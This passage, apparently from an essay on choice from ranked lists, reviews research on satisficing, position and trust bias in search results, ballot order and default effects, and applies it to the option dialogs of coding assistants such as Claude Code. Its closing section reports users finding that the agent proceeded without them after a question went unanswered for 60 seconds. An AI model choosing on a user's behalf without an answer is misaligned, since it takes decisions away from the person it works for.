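Given the distribution of amounts in this experiment, a student holding r dollars can expect to gain about 4e^(−r/4) dollars from evaluating one more sum. For short sums in the ordinary version, the estimated stopping level was $10.05 in lists of 10 and $16.38 in lists of 40. If students stopped at the best point, evaluating a sum cost them about 32 cents in the shorter lists and 7 cents in the longer ones. It's hard to see why the cost would fall that much, since the sums were equally difficult.

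Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may be following a rule of thumb from everyday life, where searching a larger selection helps them learn what is available. The students didn't need to learn this, because the experimenters had shown them how the amounts were distributed.

The figures also fit a simpler description. Students may have been looking for roughly the best option they could expect on a list of a given length, which would make them more demanding when the list was longer. On average, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8 options were above the estimated stopping level in lists of 10, 20 and 40 short sums. For long sums the averages were between 1.7 and 2.7, so students seem to have settled for less when checking was harder.

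The standard that makes an option acceptable may therefore depend partly on the list. With short sums, a typical student would have stopped at $12 in a list of 10 options but kept going in a list of 40. Some standards don't change with the length of the list, such as a company rule that customer data must stay on its own servers.

### A formula for reliability

Suppose that the standard is fixed and that the highest-ranked acceptable option is at rank k. Every option above it is then unacceptable, so a person reading from the top has to get past k − 1 bad options and then recognise the good one. Three probabilities determine how likely this is:

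- a is the false-acceptance rate, the chance that the person accepts an unacceptable option on inspecting it.
- c is the chance that the person reads on after rejecting an option.
- m is the miss rate, the chance that the person rejects or overlooks an acceptable option on reaching it.

The person gets past one bad option by rejecting it and then reading on, which has probability c(1 − a). They must do this k − 1 times and then avoid a miss, so

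P(picks the highest-ranked acceptable option) = [c(1 − a)]^(k−1) × (1 − m).

For illustration, let c = 0.97, a = 0.02 and m = 0.10. These aren't estimates from any experiment. The chance of getting past one bad option is 0.97 × 0.98, or about 0.951. The table shows what happens to 100 people at each rank.

| Rank of the highest-ranked acceptable option | Pick it | Reach it but miss it | Take an unacceptable option above it | Stop reading before reaching it |
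|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 73 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| 10 | 57 | 6 | 15 | 22 |
| 20 | 34 | 4 | 25 | 37 |

(The second row adds up to 99 because of rounding.)

Someone who correctly rejects each bad option 98% of the time, and almost always reads on, still has only about a one in three chance of picking the right option at rank 20. At each of the 19 options before it, they run a small risk of accepting a bad option or stopping. When the right option is at rank 1, the only problem is misses, where people reject the right option. At rank 20, eliminating misses would raise the success rate only from 34% to 38%. Eliminating false acceptances would raise it to 50%, and having everyone always read on would raise it to 61%.

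The chance of ending up with something acceptable can be higher than the formula's figure, because the search continues after a miss.

This model relies heavily on the assumptions that the probabilities are the same at every rank and that each step is independent, so what has happened so far doesn't change the chances at the next option. The cascade model of web search and the model in Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022), *A simple satisficing model*, multiply probabilities in the same way, but neither has a separate term for giving up partway down the list.

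The independence assumption fails if some people are more likely to read on than others. Suppose half of the people always read on and the other half read on with probability 0.94. The average is still 0.97, but the success rate at rank 20 rises from 34% to 40%, because most of the people still reading by then are those who always read on. A formula that uses averages can therefore underestimate the success rate in long lists.

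### What experiments show about giving up

Sandorf and colleagues tested how people in the UK choose wine. In one group, 424 people could reveal up to nine bottles one at a time by clicking a button, and could choose any bottle they had revealed or none. They revealed a first bottle in 69% of choices, a fifth in 29% and a ninth in 8%. After revealing a bottle, they went on to the next about 77% of the time on average.

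That 77% is a lower limit for c, because some people stopped when they found a wine they liked. The figure doesn't show how many gave up without finding an acceptable one. A strict satisficer would always take the last bottle they had revealed. People did this, with more bottles still available, in just over a quarter of all choices, or roughly two in five of those in which they looked at any wine.

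The position effect persisted in a second group, who saw all nine bottles at once. They chose the first bottle 12% of the time and the ninth 5% of the time, even though the bottles were selected at random for each person, so later ones were no worse on average.

De Lara and Dean (2024), in *Rational Choice Overload*, came closer to measuring the formula's quantity. Participants again chose among sums, but they started with a fallback worth 6 points, which they didn't have to calculate. They could uncover 1, 10, 15 or 20 alternatives in a fixed order, with a delay of about three seconds between them. The experimenters could therefore see whether people reached an option better than the fallback and whether they took it.

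In the main version, 307 people often kept the fallback when something better was on the list. With a single alternative they did so 9% of the time. With 10, 15 and 20 alternatives the figures were 38%, 41% and 44%. In the longest lists, the 44% breaks down as follows:

- In 5% of lists, people uncovered nothing.
- In 19%, they started but stopped before reaching anything better.
- In 20%, they uncovered something better and kept the fallback anyway.

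People therefore uncovered a better option in 76% of the longest lists, but kept the fallback in about a quarter of those cases. That share is well above the 10% miss rate in the illustration, though it may overstate the problem because some people could have clicked through options without working them out. The same calculation gives only about 8% for lists with a single alternative.

At most 56% of choices in the longest lists can have gone to the first better option, because people kept the fallback in the other 44%. The true share is probably lower, as some people will have kept looking and found a larger amount, or picked a smaller one by mistake. With the illustrative inputs, the formula gives 58% when the only acceptable option is equally likely to be at any of 20 ranks. Some of the longest lists had more than one better option, which would put the first one nearer the top and make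 the task easier. The illustrative inputs therefore look optimistic for lists of sums that people uncover one at a time.

The experiment also provides evidence that the chance of stopping at each step depends on the steps before it. De Lara and Dean told participants that all the amounts in a list came from either a good source or a bad one, each equally likely. A run of low amounts suggested the bad source, and participants who saw one were more likely to give up. Participants were also more likely to stop the further they had gone, which may reflect tiredness.

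This matters because every option above the first acceptable one is unacceptable, and people who have seen only unacceptable options may conclude that the rest of the list is no better. A programmer who rejects an assistant's first three suggestions has some reason to doubt the fourth. If c falls with each rejection, the success rate will drop faster with rank than the formula predicts.

A second version of the experiment used a single source, so early amounts gave no information about later ones. People still kept the fallback more often in longer lists, but the increase was smaller, and low amounts had much less influence on when they stopped.

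### Searching with an AI helper

In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023) tested whether people search differently when an AI system helps them. Participants turned two on-screen dials to find the combination with the highest score. There were 576 combinations, and participants could try as many as they liked before settling on one. They did two tasks alone and then two with an AI helper that controlled one of the dials. The analysis covers 397 people.

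Participants tried an average of 43 settings across the two solo tasks and 30 across the two with the helper. They explored new regions about as often as before but did less fine-tuning around settings they had already found. Their scores, adjusted for differences between tasks, were about 3% lower with the helper, even though it compared two settings every time the participant submitted one.

The number of settings fell by about five when people got the helper, which suggests that they were relying on it for some of the work. Everyone worked alone first, so fatigue could have caused some of the decline, but the number hardly changed between the two solo tasks or between the two assisted ones.

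The fall in scores came mainly from participants who had to limit their losses instead of collecting points. With the helper, they tried 20 fewer settings across the two tasks. Those collecting points tried 6 fewer, and their scores barely changed. The half of participants who knew the highest score they could achieve cut their search by about 6 settings, while the others cut theirs by 19. A clear target may help people keep looking, although in this experiment it did not prevent their scores from falling.

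In terms of the formula, the helper seems to have lowered c. The comparison is loose because the participants adjusted dials instead of choosing from a ranked list, and no fixed standard separated acceptable settings from unacceptable ones. The helper was also a simple search program that sometimes moved to worse settings on purpose.

Word suggestions on a phone keyboard could provide a more direct measurement. If people are copying a text, the experimenter knows which word they want next. Whenever that word appears among the suggestions and the person types it out anyway, the experimenter can count a miss and record the word's rank.

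Even this measure needs care, because ignoring suggestions can be sensible. If looking at them takes half a second and accepting the right one saves two seconds of typing, looking saves time overall only when the wanted word appears in more than a quarter of the lists. A fast typist might therefore ignore many correct suggestions without losing time, whereas a programmer who ignores a coding assistant's list must work out an approach alone. Miss rates from keyboards might overestimate how often people miss good suggestions when finding an answer unaided takes much longer.

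None of these experiments measured how often people pick the highest-ranked acceptable option from a list written by a current language model. Xu and colleagues tested model suggestions, but they showed only two per question, and their counts aren't error rates. The formula's inputs for an AI assistant's list are therefore still guesses. The true values probably depend on how clearly the assistant describes each option and how easily the person can check it.

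### Whether long lists put people off

If people choose less reliably from longer lists, a list could in principle become so long that they would choose better from a shorter one. Psychologists call this choice overload. The term covers several outcomes, including lower satisfaction with the choice and not choosing at all. Interest in it grew after Iyengar and Lepper's 2000 experiment with jam displays, and researchers have since disagreed about how common it is.

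*Can there ever be too many options?* (Scheibehenne, Todd and Greifeneder, 2010) combined 63 experimental conditions from 50 published and unpublished experiments, with 5,036 participants. The average effect of having more options was virtually zero, but results varied considerably between studies. Some found clear choice overload, and others found that a larger selection made choosing easier or more satisfying. The analysis identified several conditions that might be necessary for overload, but none that was enough to produce it.

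Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman argued in 2015 that choice overload is a robust effect once four factors are taken into account. As de Lara and Dean summarise the analysis, the factors that make overload more likely are a difficult decision, a complex set of options, uncertainty about one's own preferences, and the goal a person has in choosing.

An average of zero is compatible with both positions, since overload in some settings could cancel out benefits in others. The two sides disagree about whether the four factors can predict when overload will occur. Scheibehenne and colleagues had already tested several possible causes in their own experiments. According to a summary in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, most of the experiments showed no overload, and the only relevant factor that increased it was having to justify the choice. People who choose from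 an AI system's suggestions at work may well have to justify their choices.

De Lara and Dean's results suggest that overload can occur, at least when people have a fallback and checking each option takes effort. People were 32 percentage points more likely to keep the fallback when something better was available if they had 10 or more alternatives instead of one. Going from 10 alternatives to 20 made no statistically clear difference, so most of the increase came from having to search at all.

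About 16 of the 32 points came from people who started searching and stopped too soon, and another 12 came from people who uncovered something better and didn't take it. Avoidance of long lists, a common explanation for overload, accounted for only about 4 points, since nearly everyone uncovered at least one alternative.

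## When people read rank as a sign of quality

People often choose the top option because they never look at the others. But they also seem to favour it over options they have looked at. A programmer might read all four of a coding assistant's suggestions, find the first two about equally good, and take the first.

A programmer may choose the first suggestion because comparing options carefully takes work, and someone who already has a decent option may not bother. The programmer may also assume that the assistant put the best option first, and treat the order as information that the one-line descriptions leave out. Order may also matter even when it carries no information, for example because the first item on any list stands out.

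These explanations predict different behavior when a ranking gets worse. Suppose the assistant's maker starts putting a sponsor's service first. Programmers who chose the top option because they trusted the ranking should eventually stop trusting it. Those who chose it to save effort, or because it stood out, would probably keep choosing the top option.

### Swapped and reversed search results

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eyes of Cornell University students as they searched Google. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. That could mean the first result was usually better, so in a second experiment the researchers swapped Google's top two results for some students and reversed the whole list for others, without any of the students suspecting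 anything.

Judges separately compared the relevance of the results' summaries. The table combines the normal and swapped lists and counts the cases where a student clicked only one of the top two results.

| Judges' verdict | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|
| First more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second more relevant | 15 | 9 |

If relevance alone had mattered, the middle row would be roughly even and the bottom row would be the reverse of the top one. Relevance did matter, since the students chose the second result much more often when it was better, but even then they chose the first more often than the second. Joachims and colleagues call this "trust bias" and conclude that people substantially trust the search engine's ranking.

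The evidence for trust is weaker than it looks in the table. Only 11 students across the normal and swapped groups had usable eye-tracking data, so a few trusting people could account for many of the clicks. In the first experiment, students had looked at the second result before only 57% of their clicks on the first. Many of the other clicks on the first result could have come from satisficing, which requires no particular trust in Google.

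The average rank of a clicked result was 2.66 in the normal lists and 4.03 in the reversed ones. If the students had gone by position alone, it would have stayed at 2.66. If they had gone by relevance alone, clicking the same results wherever they appeared, it would have risen to 8.34 in a reversed list of ten (11 − 2.66). The actual shift was about a quarter as large. The students also looked at more results and clicked less often in the reversed lists, so they seem to have noticed that the lists were poor.

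*In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) used the same three kinds of list and also found a strong bias towards higher links, even when their summaries were less relevant. Students examined the worse lists more closely, but this didn't fully make up for the lower quality. The two papers share most of their authors, so they are not independent evidence. But a Microsoft study, *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (Guan and Cutrell, 2007), similarly found that when the result people needed was low on the first page, they searched for longer and found it less often.

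Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, gave 30 science students in Dublin a copy of Google that showed some lists in the usual order and others in reverse. The students used it to answer questions about computer science, such as who invented the programming language Java. The table shows how often they clicked first on the results that Google ranked best and worst of the ten.

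| | Shown at the top | Shown at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Google's best result | 70% | 10% |
| Google's worst result | 41% | 2% |

Moving the best result from top to bottom reduced how often students chose it by 60 percentage points. Replacing the worst result with the best made a difference of 29 points at the top of the page and 8 at the bottom. Another group of students, who saw the results in random order, ranked them much as Google had, so the first group's preference for the top wasn't due to disagreement with Google about quality.

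Keane and colleagues lean towards satisficing as the explanation. Someone who wants to know who invented Java only needs a page with the answer, and even the tenth result may have had it. The ranking exercise can't settle this, because it shows which results people preferred but not which were good enough. Keane and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which people favoured the top results even in a simple text list. That is evidence against trust in Google specifically as the explanation, although people may expect any list of search results to start with the best.

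*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, by Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, repeated Pan and colleagues' design in 2016 with 25 students in Germany and found a much weaker effect of rank. The students spent an average of 37.6 seconds on the results page when the list was reversed, compared with 16.5 seconds when it was in normal order. With the list reversed, about half of their first clicks went to Google's best result at the very bottom, which the Dublin students had chosen only 10% of the time. Position had more influence than relevance on what the students looked at, but less on what they clicked.

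Users may have become better at searching in the intervening decade. But many of these students were studying library and information management, and some may have taken courses on web search. The students also rated the relevance of the results themselves after each task. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this better than using outside judges, but it could exaggerate the influence of relevance, since people may rate a result more highly because they have just chosen it.

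The students thought the swapped and reversed lists were all in Google's usual order. Either trusting that order or wanting to save effort would have led them to favour the top results, so the clicks alone aren't enough to distinguish the two motives.

### Ballots and shuffled emails

If position effects arose only because people read rank as a sign of quality, they should disappear when people know that the order is unrelated to quality. Elections come close to this condition, because many ballots list candidates in an order set by lottery or rotation. Ho and Imai (2008) studied California's ballot lottery from 1978 to 2002. Novarese and Wilson (2013), in *Being in the Right Place*, summarise this and similar research as showing that voters tend to favour the candidate at the top, and that the advantage is larger when there are more candidates.

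When a lottery decides ballot order, the candidates listed first are no better on average than the rest, but some voters may not know this and may assume that the first name is there for a reason. Most researchers have instead assumed that voters satisfice, meaning that they choose the first candidate they find acceptable. Meredith and Salant (2013) tested that assumption in elections with several winners and rejected it.

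In *Being in the Right Place*, a revised version of the 2013 paper, Harris, Novarese and Wilson (2018) looked more closely at the causes. They used New Economics Papers, a service that emails economists lists of new research in their fields. Its editors usually try to put the most interesting papers near the top. The researchers shuffled the list in about a third of 530 emails without telling subscribers, and they recorded who downloaded what. The table compares the first and last papers with the average paper.

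| Place in the email | Downloads in the usual order | Downloads in shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| First | 57% above average | 42% above average |
| Last | 9% above average | 23% above average |

Harris and colleagues rejected three common explanations as the main cause of the advantage at the top:

- **Simple item order.** If the first paper did well only because editors had put a good one there, shuffling would have removed its advantage. It reduced the estimated advantage by only about 30%.
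- **Quality signals.** If subscribers downloaded the first paper because they thought higher meant better, downloads should never rise further down the list. But the last paper got about a quarter more than the one just above it.
- **Choice fatigue.** If people worked down the list and found each download more of an effort, downloads should again never rise towards the bottom.

The remaining explanations all allow for an advantage at both ends of the list. Some subscribers may start at the top and others at the bottom, or the same person may do both at different times. Or the first and last papers may take less effort to choose, either because they stand out or because people who reach the bottom reconsider the papers nearest the bottom on their way back up.

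Download times helped to separate these possibilities. When people downloaded at least three papers from one email, they went strictly down the list about two-thirds of the time, strictly up it 3–6% of the time, and in both directions the remaining 27–30% of the time. Too few people worked upwards to explain the advantage at the bottom, so Harris and colleagues favour the idea that papers at the two ends take less effort to choose.

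This shows that belief in the ranking can't be the only cause, but it could be one of several. Downloads would follow the same pattern if subscribers expected higher papers to be better and the last paper also stood out because nothing came after it. Harris and colleagues accept that shuffling doesn't rule out belief, since subscribers may have kept expecting the best papers first. Their case against belief rests on the rise at the bottom, but any account would need a separate cause for that rise, so the evidence doesn't show that belief was only a minor factor.

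Novarese and Wilson also found that the cause of the first paper's advantage depended on the length of the list. In short lists, the advantage disappeared when they shuffled the order. In long lists, it remained, and the last paper gained an advantage too. Perhaps people read all of a short list and judge each item on its merits. A coding assistant's four suggestions would be a short list by this standard, but the comparison is imperfect because subscribers could download as many papers as they liked, while the programmer has to pick one suggestion.

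### Telling people that the order is random

Fong, Natan and Pantle (2024), in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, argue that shuffling a list without telling people can't separate effort from belief. In their model, a person decides whether to open an option by weighing what they can already see against what they expect to find and the effort involved. In simplified form,

appeal of opening an option = visible value + expected hidden value − effort.

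The last two terms can both change with rank. If people treat the option at rank 5 as two points less appealing than an identical-looking one at rank 1, the gap may come from the extra trouble of reaching it, from an expectation that its hidden value is lower, or from some of each. Shuffling the list breaks the actual link between rank and hidden value, but people's expectations don't change until they notice that the link is gone.

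The researchers solved this by telling some participants that the order was random. In the first experiment, 961 participants chose from lists of ten products over ten rounds. Each product had a visible bonus averaging 20 points and a hidden one averaging 40. Clicking on a product revealed its hidden bonus. Participants earned both bonuses from the product they chose, minus one point for each click.

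Two groups saw the products in random order. One knew the order was random, and the other received no explanation. A third group, which also received no explanation, generally saw the products with the largest hidden bonuses at the top. The visible bonus was unrelated to rank in every group.

Even people who knew that the order was random clicked more on products near the top. The effect was stronger when the order was informative, and it grew as participants gained experience. Fong and colleagues estimate that when the order was informative, effort accounted for 35% of the difference in clicks between first and tenth place, and the belief that higher-ranked products were better accounted for the other 65%.

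People who saw a random order without explanation behaved much like those who knew it was random. This suggests that an unannounced shuffle measures effort well enough when people have no particular expectations about the order. That seems to have been true of these participants, who were searching an unfamiliar list of made-up products. It may not be true of people who have used a search engine for years and have come to expect the best results at the top.

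A second experiment, with 3,533 participants, recreated that situation by giving people time to learn. Some saw products in an informative order for ten rounds, and then the order became random without warning. In the first random round, they clicked the first product as often as people whose order was still informative, and 50% more often than people who had known from the start that their order was random. A researcher who measured only that round would have wrongly attributed the extra clicks to effort instead of an outdated belief that the order was informative.

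The same problem could affect Ursu's estimate that moving up one place in Expedia's list was worth $1.92. If people didn't know their hotels were in random order, some of that value may reflect a belief that Expedia puts better hotels first. The estimate would then be too high as a measure of effort.

Telling people that the order is random isolates the effect of believing that rank signals quality. Fong and colleagues' 35% for effort, however, also includes a general tendency to read from the top, which may affect people even when all the options are equally easy to reach. The method depends on participants having understood and believed what the experimenters told them.

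Asking people what they believe about rank may not reveal much about how they use it. At the end of the second experiment, participants predicted the hidden bonuses at different ranks. People who had seen informative lists had clicked the top product more often than the others, but they were no less likely to predict the same bonus at every rank. The question may have confused them, or the reward for a correct answer may have been too small. Either way, a programmer who says that an assistant's ranking doesn't affect them may still be relying on it.

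### Second of eight or fourth of sixteen

People also judge an option by its stated rank when they can't see the rest of the list. Bocconi University's *Second out of 8 or Fourth out of 16?* describes eight experiments by Barnea, Moon and Silverman, with more than 4,400 participants. People generally preferred an option ranked second of 8 to one ranked fourth of 16, although both are a quarter of the way down their lists. Managers with hiring experience preferred a candidate ranked third of 12 employees to one ranked sixth of 24, even when they compared them side by side. In another experiment, most people chose a pen ranked second of 8 over an identical one ranked fourth of 16.

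Barnea and colleagues conclude that people mainly judge an option by its distance from the top, so second place is one step away and fourth is three, regardless of how many options rank below. The preference weakened when the researchers reminded people how many alternatives each option had beaten, which supports this conclusion.

It is reasonable to slightly prefer an option ranked second of 8 to one ranked fourth of 16. The option ranked second beats 6 of its 7 rivals, or 86%, while the one ranked fourth beats 12 of 15, or 80%. If both lists were random samples from the same population, the second of 8 would on average be better than about 78% of that population and the fourth of 16 better than about 76%. But people can't have been relying on this small difference alone, because in an experiment with water bottles they preferred the option from the shorter list even when its percentile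 rank was worse.

People who judge a suggestion by its distance from the top of an AI system's list may give too little weight to the list's length. The fourth suggestion is always three places from the top, but in a list of four the system rated it lowest, while in a list of twenty the system rated it above 16 others.

### When following the ranking makes sense

Relying on rank can be a good way to choose. In Fong and colleagues' first experiment, people with informative lists averaged 68.4 points a round, while people who knew their lists were in random order averaged 67.2. Google's order was also informative, but far from perfect. In Joachims and colleagues' normal lists, the judges preferred the second result to the first in 20 of 85 cases, so always clicking the first result would have meant missing the better of the two nearly a quarter of the time.

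Whether to check depends on how often the top option is right, how much a mistake costs and how much work checking takes. Let p be the chance that the top option is right, L the cost of choosing it when it is wrong, and t the cost of checking. If a check would always reveal the mistake in time to avoid it, following the ranking without checking is better when

(1 − p) × L < t.

Suppose the coding assistant's first suggestion is right 95% of the time and checking it takes 10 minutes. If a wrong choice takes an hour to undo, the expected loss from not checking is 0.05 × 60, or 3 minutes, so the programmer should take the suggestion without checking. If undoing it would take two eight-hour days, the expected loss rises to 48 minutes, and the programmer should check. A fingerprint examiner's mistake could send an innocent person to prison, so hardly any probability that the first suggestion is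 right would be high enough to justify skipping the check.

The value of p has to come from choices that someone checked. A programmer who has accepted the first suggestion 50 times without checking it has no evidence that it was right. The suggestion also has to be right for the chooser, so p should be lower if the ranking favours a sponsor, or if the programmer has information that the assistant lacks, such as the rule about customer data.

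People find it harder to adjust when the ranking itself changes. In part of their second experiment, Fong and colleagues moved the two products with the smallest hidden bonuses to the top without warning. Participants searched further when their first clicks disappointed them, and adapted over several rounds. They could adapt because every click showed them a number, but a programmer who picks a sign-in method may not find out for months whether the second suggestion would have been better.

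## Preselected and recommended options

Moving an option to the top of a list makes people more likely to see it and to trust it. People can end up with a default without noticing or trusting it, because keeping it takes little or no action. Psychologists and economists usually explain the effect of defaults in three ways: keeping the default saves effort, people take it as advice, and they judge the alternatives against it.

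### Why people keep a default

Keeping a default saves people the work of changing it, such as filling in a form or typing a different answer, and the work of deciding. For example, a programmer who presses Enter on a preselected sign-in method doesn't have to learn how the other three differ. Even if designers make every option one keystroke away, the programmer still has to compare them to choose. Effort should matter less when the choice is important enough to justify an hour's reading, or when the person already knows what they want.

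People also take a default as advice. Somebody set it, presumably for a reason, so a person who knows little about the subject may sensibly accept it. People are less likely to follow a default if they distrust whoever set it, learn that the choice was arbitrary, or know something relevant that the setter didn't, such as the company's rule about customer data.

The third explanation relies on loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Suppose an outside identity service would save the programmer 5 hours of upkeep a month, and running a library on the company's own server would give control that is worth 6 hours. With no default, the programmer picks the library. Now suppose the outside service is preselected and losses count double. Switching to the library gains 6 and loses 5, which feels like 10, so the programmer stays with the service. If the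 library is preselected, switching gains 5 and loses 6, which feels like 12, so the programmer stays with the library. In general, people switch only if

value gained > λ × value lost,

where λ is the extra weight on losses, here 2. This effect should weaken if people compare the options before any of them is selected, or if they don't yet think of the default as something they have. A preselected line in a dialog may not feel like a possession. It probably feels more like one once the assistant has written 500 lines of code around it.

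### Automatic enrolment in a pension plan

In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large American company that changed its retirement savings plan in April 1998. Before the change, employees had to sign up. Afterwards, the company enrolled new employees automatically unless they opted out, and put 3% of their salary into a money market fund, a low-risk investment with low returns.

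About 86% of employees hired under the new rule were in the plan in mid-1999, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before the rule took effect, even though the earlier group had had longer to join. The employees weren't randomly assigned, but differences between one year's recruits and the next seem unlikely to explain a gap of 37 percentage points.

The default also affected how much people saved. About three in five of the automatically enrolled participants kept both the 3% rate and the money market fund, or roughly half of everyone hired under the new rule. Only about 1% of participants hired the year before had chosen that combination. The company added money for contributions of up to 6% of salary, so people who stayed at 3% received only half of what it offered. Automatic enrolment brought in many people who would otherwise have saved nothing, but it probably also lowered the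 contributions of some who would have signed up at a higher rate.

Madrian and Shea thought both inertia and perceived advice influenced employees. Their best evidence for perceived advice comes from employees hired before the change, who still had to sign up for themselves. Those who signed up after the change were more likely to choose the new default fund than those who had signed up earlier. The default saved them no effort, since they had to make a choice either way. They seem to have treated the company's choice for other people as a recommendation.

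### How large default effects usually are

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default shifted choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83).

Effects on choices are hard to interpret in standard deviations. *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, the researchers' summary in Behavioral Scientist, reports that the preselected option has an average advantage of 27% when there are two options. This must mean percentage points, because by a standard conversion, 0.68 standard deviations multiplies the odds of choosing an option by about 3.4, which would raise its share from 50% to 77%.

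By the same conversion, preselecting an option that people choose 10% of the time would raise its share to 28%, but preselecting one they choose 90% of the time would raise its share only to 97%. Preselecting a coding assistant's first suggestion therefore can't change much if programmers nearly always want that suggestion anyway, but it can change more choices if few of them would have picked it unprompted.

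Most studies found a positive effect, but several found no clear effect, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) cites an I² of 98%, which means that nearly all the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. It contrasts this with a 2013 claim by other researchers that default effects are "both powerful and law-like".

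The confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.83 describes the average effect, so it is a poor guide to how well the next default will work. With 58 studies and a margin of ±0.15, the individual effects must have a standard deviation of roughly 0.58. If they follow a bell curve, about one default in eight would have no effect or make people less likely to choose the preselected option. This is a rough calculation from the published averages, but it gives designers a better idea of their risk than the confidence interval does.

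Jachimowicz and colleagues also found that defaults had larger effects when people were likely to see them as advice or as the status quo. Effects were not clearly larger when the default saved effort. Defaults worked better in consumer choices and less well in environmental ones.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the average itself. Lemken points out in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* that the original studies hadn't investigated how their defaults worked, so the analysis had to assess this afterwards, and that its authors advised caution. A study of default magazine subscriptions differs from one of default electricity tariffs in many ways besides how much the default looks like advice. The weak result for effort could also mean that most of the studies made switching about equally easy, which would leave little difference to detect.

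Time pressure may explain some of the variation. White and colleagues studied defaults that committed people to the action the designer wanted. They combined four pilot experiments with four others, including a preregistered one with a nationally representative sample. According to the abstract of *The Limits of Defaults*, short decision times increased the advantage of these defaults, which was trivial or absent when people had longer to decide. This fits both the effort and the advice explanations, since people in a hurry have less chance to compare options and more reason to rely on any available cue.

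### The dispute over publication bias

The published studies may overstate the average effect because researchers and journals prefer to publish clear positive results. Suppose a default has no effect and many teams test it, each with 100 participants split evenly between two groups. Some teams will get positive results by chance, but with groups this small, a result has to reach about 0.39 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals published only the significant positive results, every published effect would be at least that large, and so would the average in a meta-analysis, even though the true effect is zero.

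Researchers have disagreed about how large the effects of "nudges" are. Nudges are changes in presentation that leave every option available, and defaults are one kind. In *The effectiveness of nudging* (2022), Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of all kinds of nudge and estimated an average effect of 0.43. Later that year, in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data. After correcting for that bias, they estimated an average effect of 0.04, with an interval from zero to 0.14.

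In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos avoided having to guess at missing studies by obtaining the records of 126 trials, published or not, run by two American nudge units. The nudges increased the intended behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials from academic journals.

Both results give good reason to doubt the average of 0.68 for defaults, but neither provides a corrected figure. The nudge units rarely changed a default; they mostly rewrote letters and sent reminders. Mertens and colleagues' data mixed defaults with reminders, labels and much else, so a corrected average near zero could include some nudges that work well, as Maier and colleagues acknowledged. Their correction also depends on inferring the missing studies from the pattern in the published ones, which is harder when the true effects differ as widely as they seem to here.

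Selective publication of chance results can't plausibly explain the pension study's 37-point difference among thousands of employees. But people remember the study partly because the difference was so large, so it is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary default.

### Defaults in prescribing software

Doctors at the University of Pennsylvania's health system ordered drugs through software that listed brand-name drugs and their generic equivalents. Patel and colleagues (2016) studied a change to this software in *Generic Medication Prescription Rates After Health System–Wide Redesign of Default Options*. The health system added a checkbox labelled "dispense as written" to the prescription screen. Unless the doctor ticked it, the prescription was for the generic, even if the doctor had picked the brand name from the list.

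The share of prescriptions for generics rose from 75.3% to 98.4%. This multiplied the odds of a generic by about 20, compared with about 6 for pension enrolment and 3.4 for the average default in the meta-analysis. The study compared prescriptions before and after the change, so other influences could have contributed, but few besides the software could have shifted a large health system that far so quickly.

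The default had an effect even though these doctors knew the subject and could override it with one click. But the figures show what the software ordered, which isn't always what the doctor had decided. Some doctors who picked a brand name may have used it as a familiar word for the drug and been happy with either version, while others may not have noticed the box. Both groups would count as keeping the default.

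The generic default also did little harm when doctors paid no attention to it, because a generic has the same active ingredient as the brand-name drug and usually costs less. Nearly every patient could take either version. In the programmer's list, however, the top option breaks the company's rule about customer data.

### Recommended options in coding assistants

In Rao's specification for Codex, the first option is also labelled "recommended", so position and advice both favour it. If the display highlights the top line, that option also becomes the default.

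Claude writes the questions and options, but Anthropic leaves their display to the application's developer. The application shows them and returns the person's selections. Anthropic's example terminal program prints numbered options, with none preselected, and waits for the person to type a number or their own answer. Another developer could show the same options with the first one highlighted, and users of that application might choose differently.

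Of the three explanations for defaults, advice seems the most important in this setting. The assistant has usually just read the code, often more of it than the programmer has, so its recommendation is informative. The label should have less influence on a programmer who knows the company's rules, and may have more on one who lacks the context for the question. One user complained to Anthropic that, with one of its models, the question dialog hid the text before it, so Claude was asking about a response the user had never seen. A person in that position has little to base a choice on except the label and a line of description.

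Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026), an account of how the company designs its tools, explains that answering Claude's questions in plain text seemed to take people longer than necessary. Anthropic therefore built a dialog that shows the options and blocks the agent until the user answers. The dialog reduces the effort of choosing any option on the list, not just the first, but typing a different answer becomes more trouble by comparison. At least one user disliked the options for a similar reason and asked for a way to go back to plain text.

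Neither Anthropic's documentation nor its account of designing the tool gives a figure for how often people take the recommended option. A high rate alone wouldn't show how much was due to the label and how much to the quality of the suggestion. Suppose 75% of programmers would choose an option without the label. If the label had the same strength as the average default in the meta-analysis, about 91% would choose the option with the label, and the company would see only the 91%.

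### Questions that lapsed after 60 seconds

In April 2026, Anthropic described the question dialog in Claude Code, its coding agent, as blocking the agent until the user answered. Around the start of July, users found that the agent carried on without them if they left a question unanswered for 60 seconds, so doing nothing also led to an outcome.

*Make Claude Code wait for your answer again*, a post by one user, describes the agent as picking for you after a minute. A dialog can contain four questions with four options each, which would leave less than four seconds to read each option, and someone reading carefully may not touch the keyboard at all. Evidence from White and colleagues suggests that this kind of time pressure also makes people rely more on defaults.

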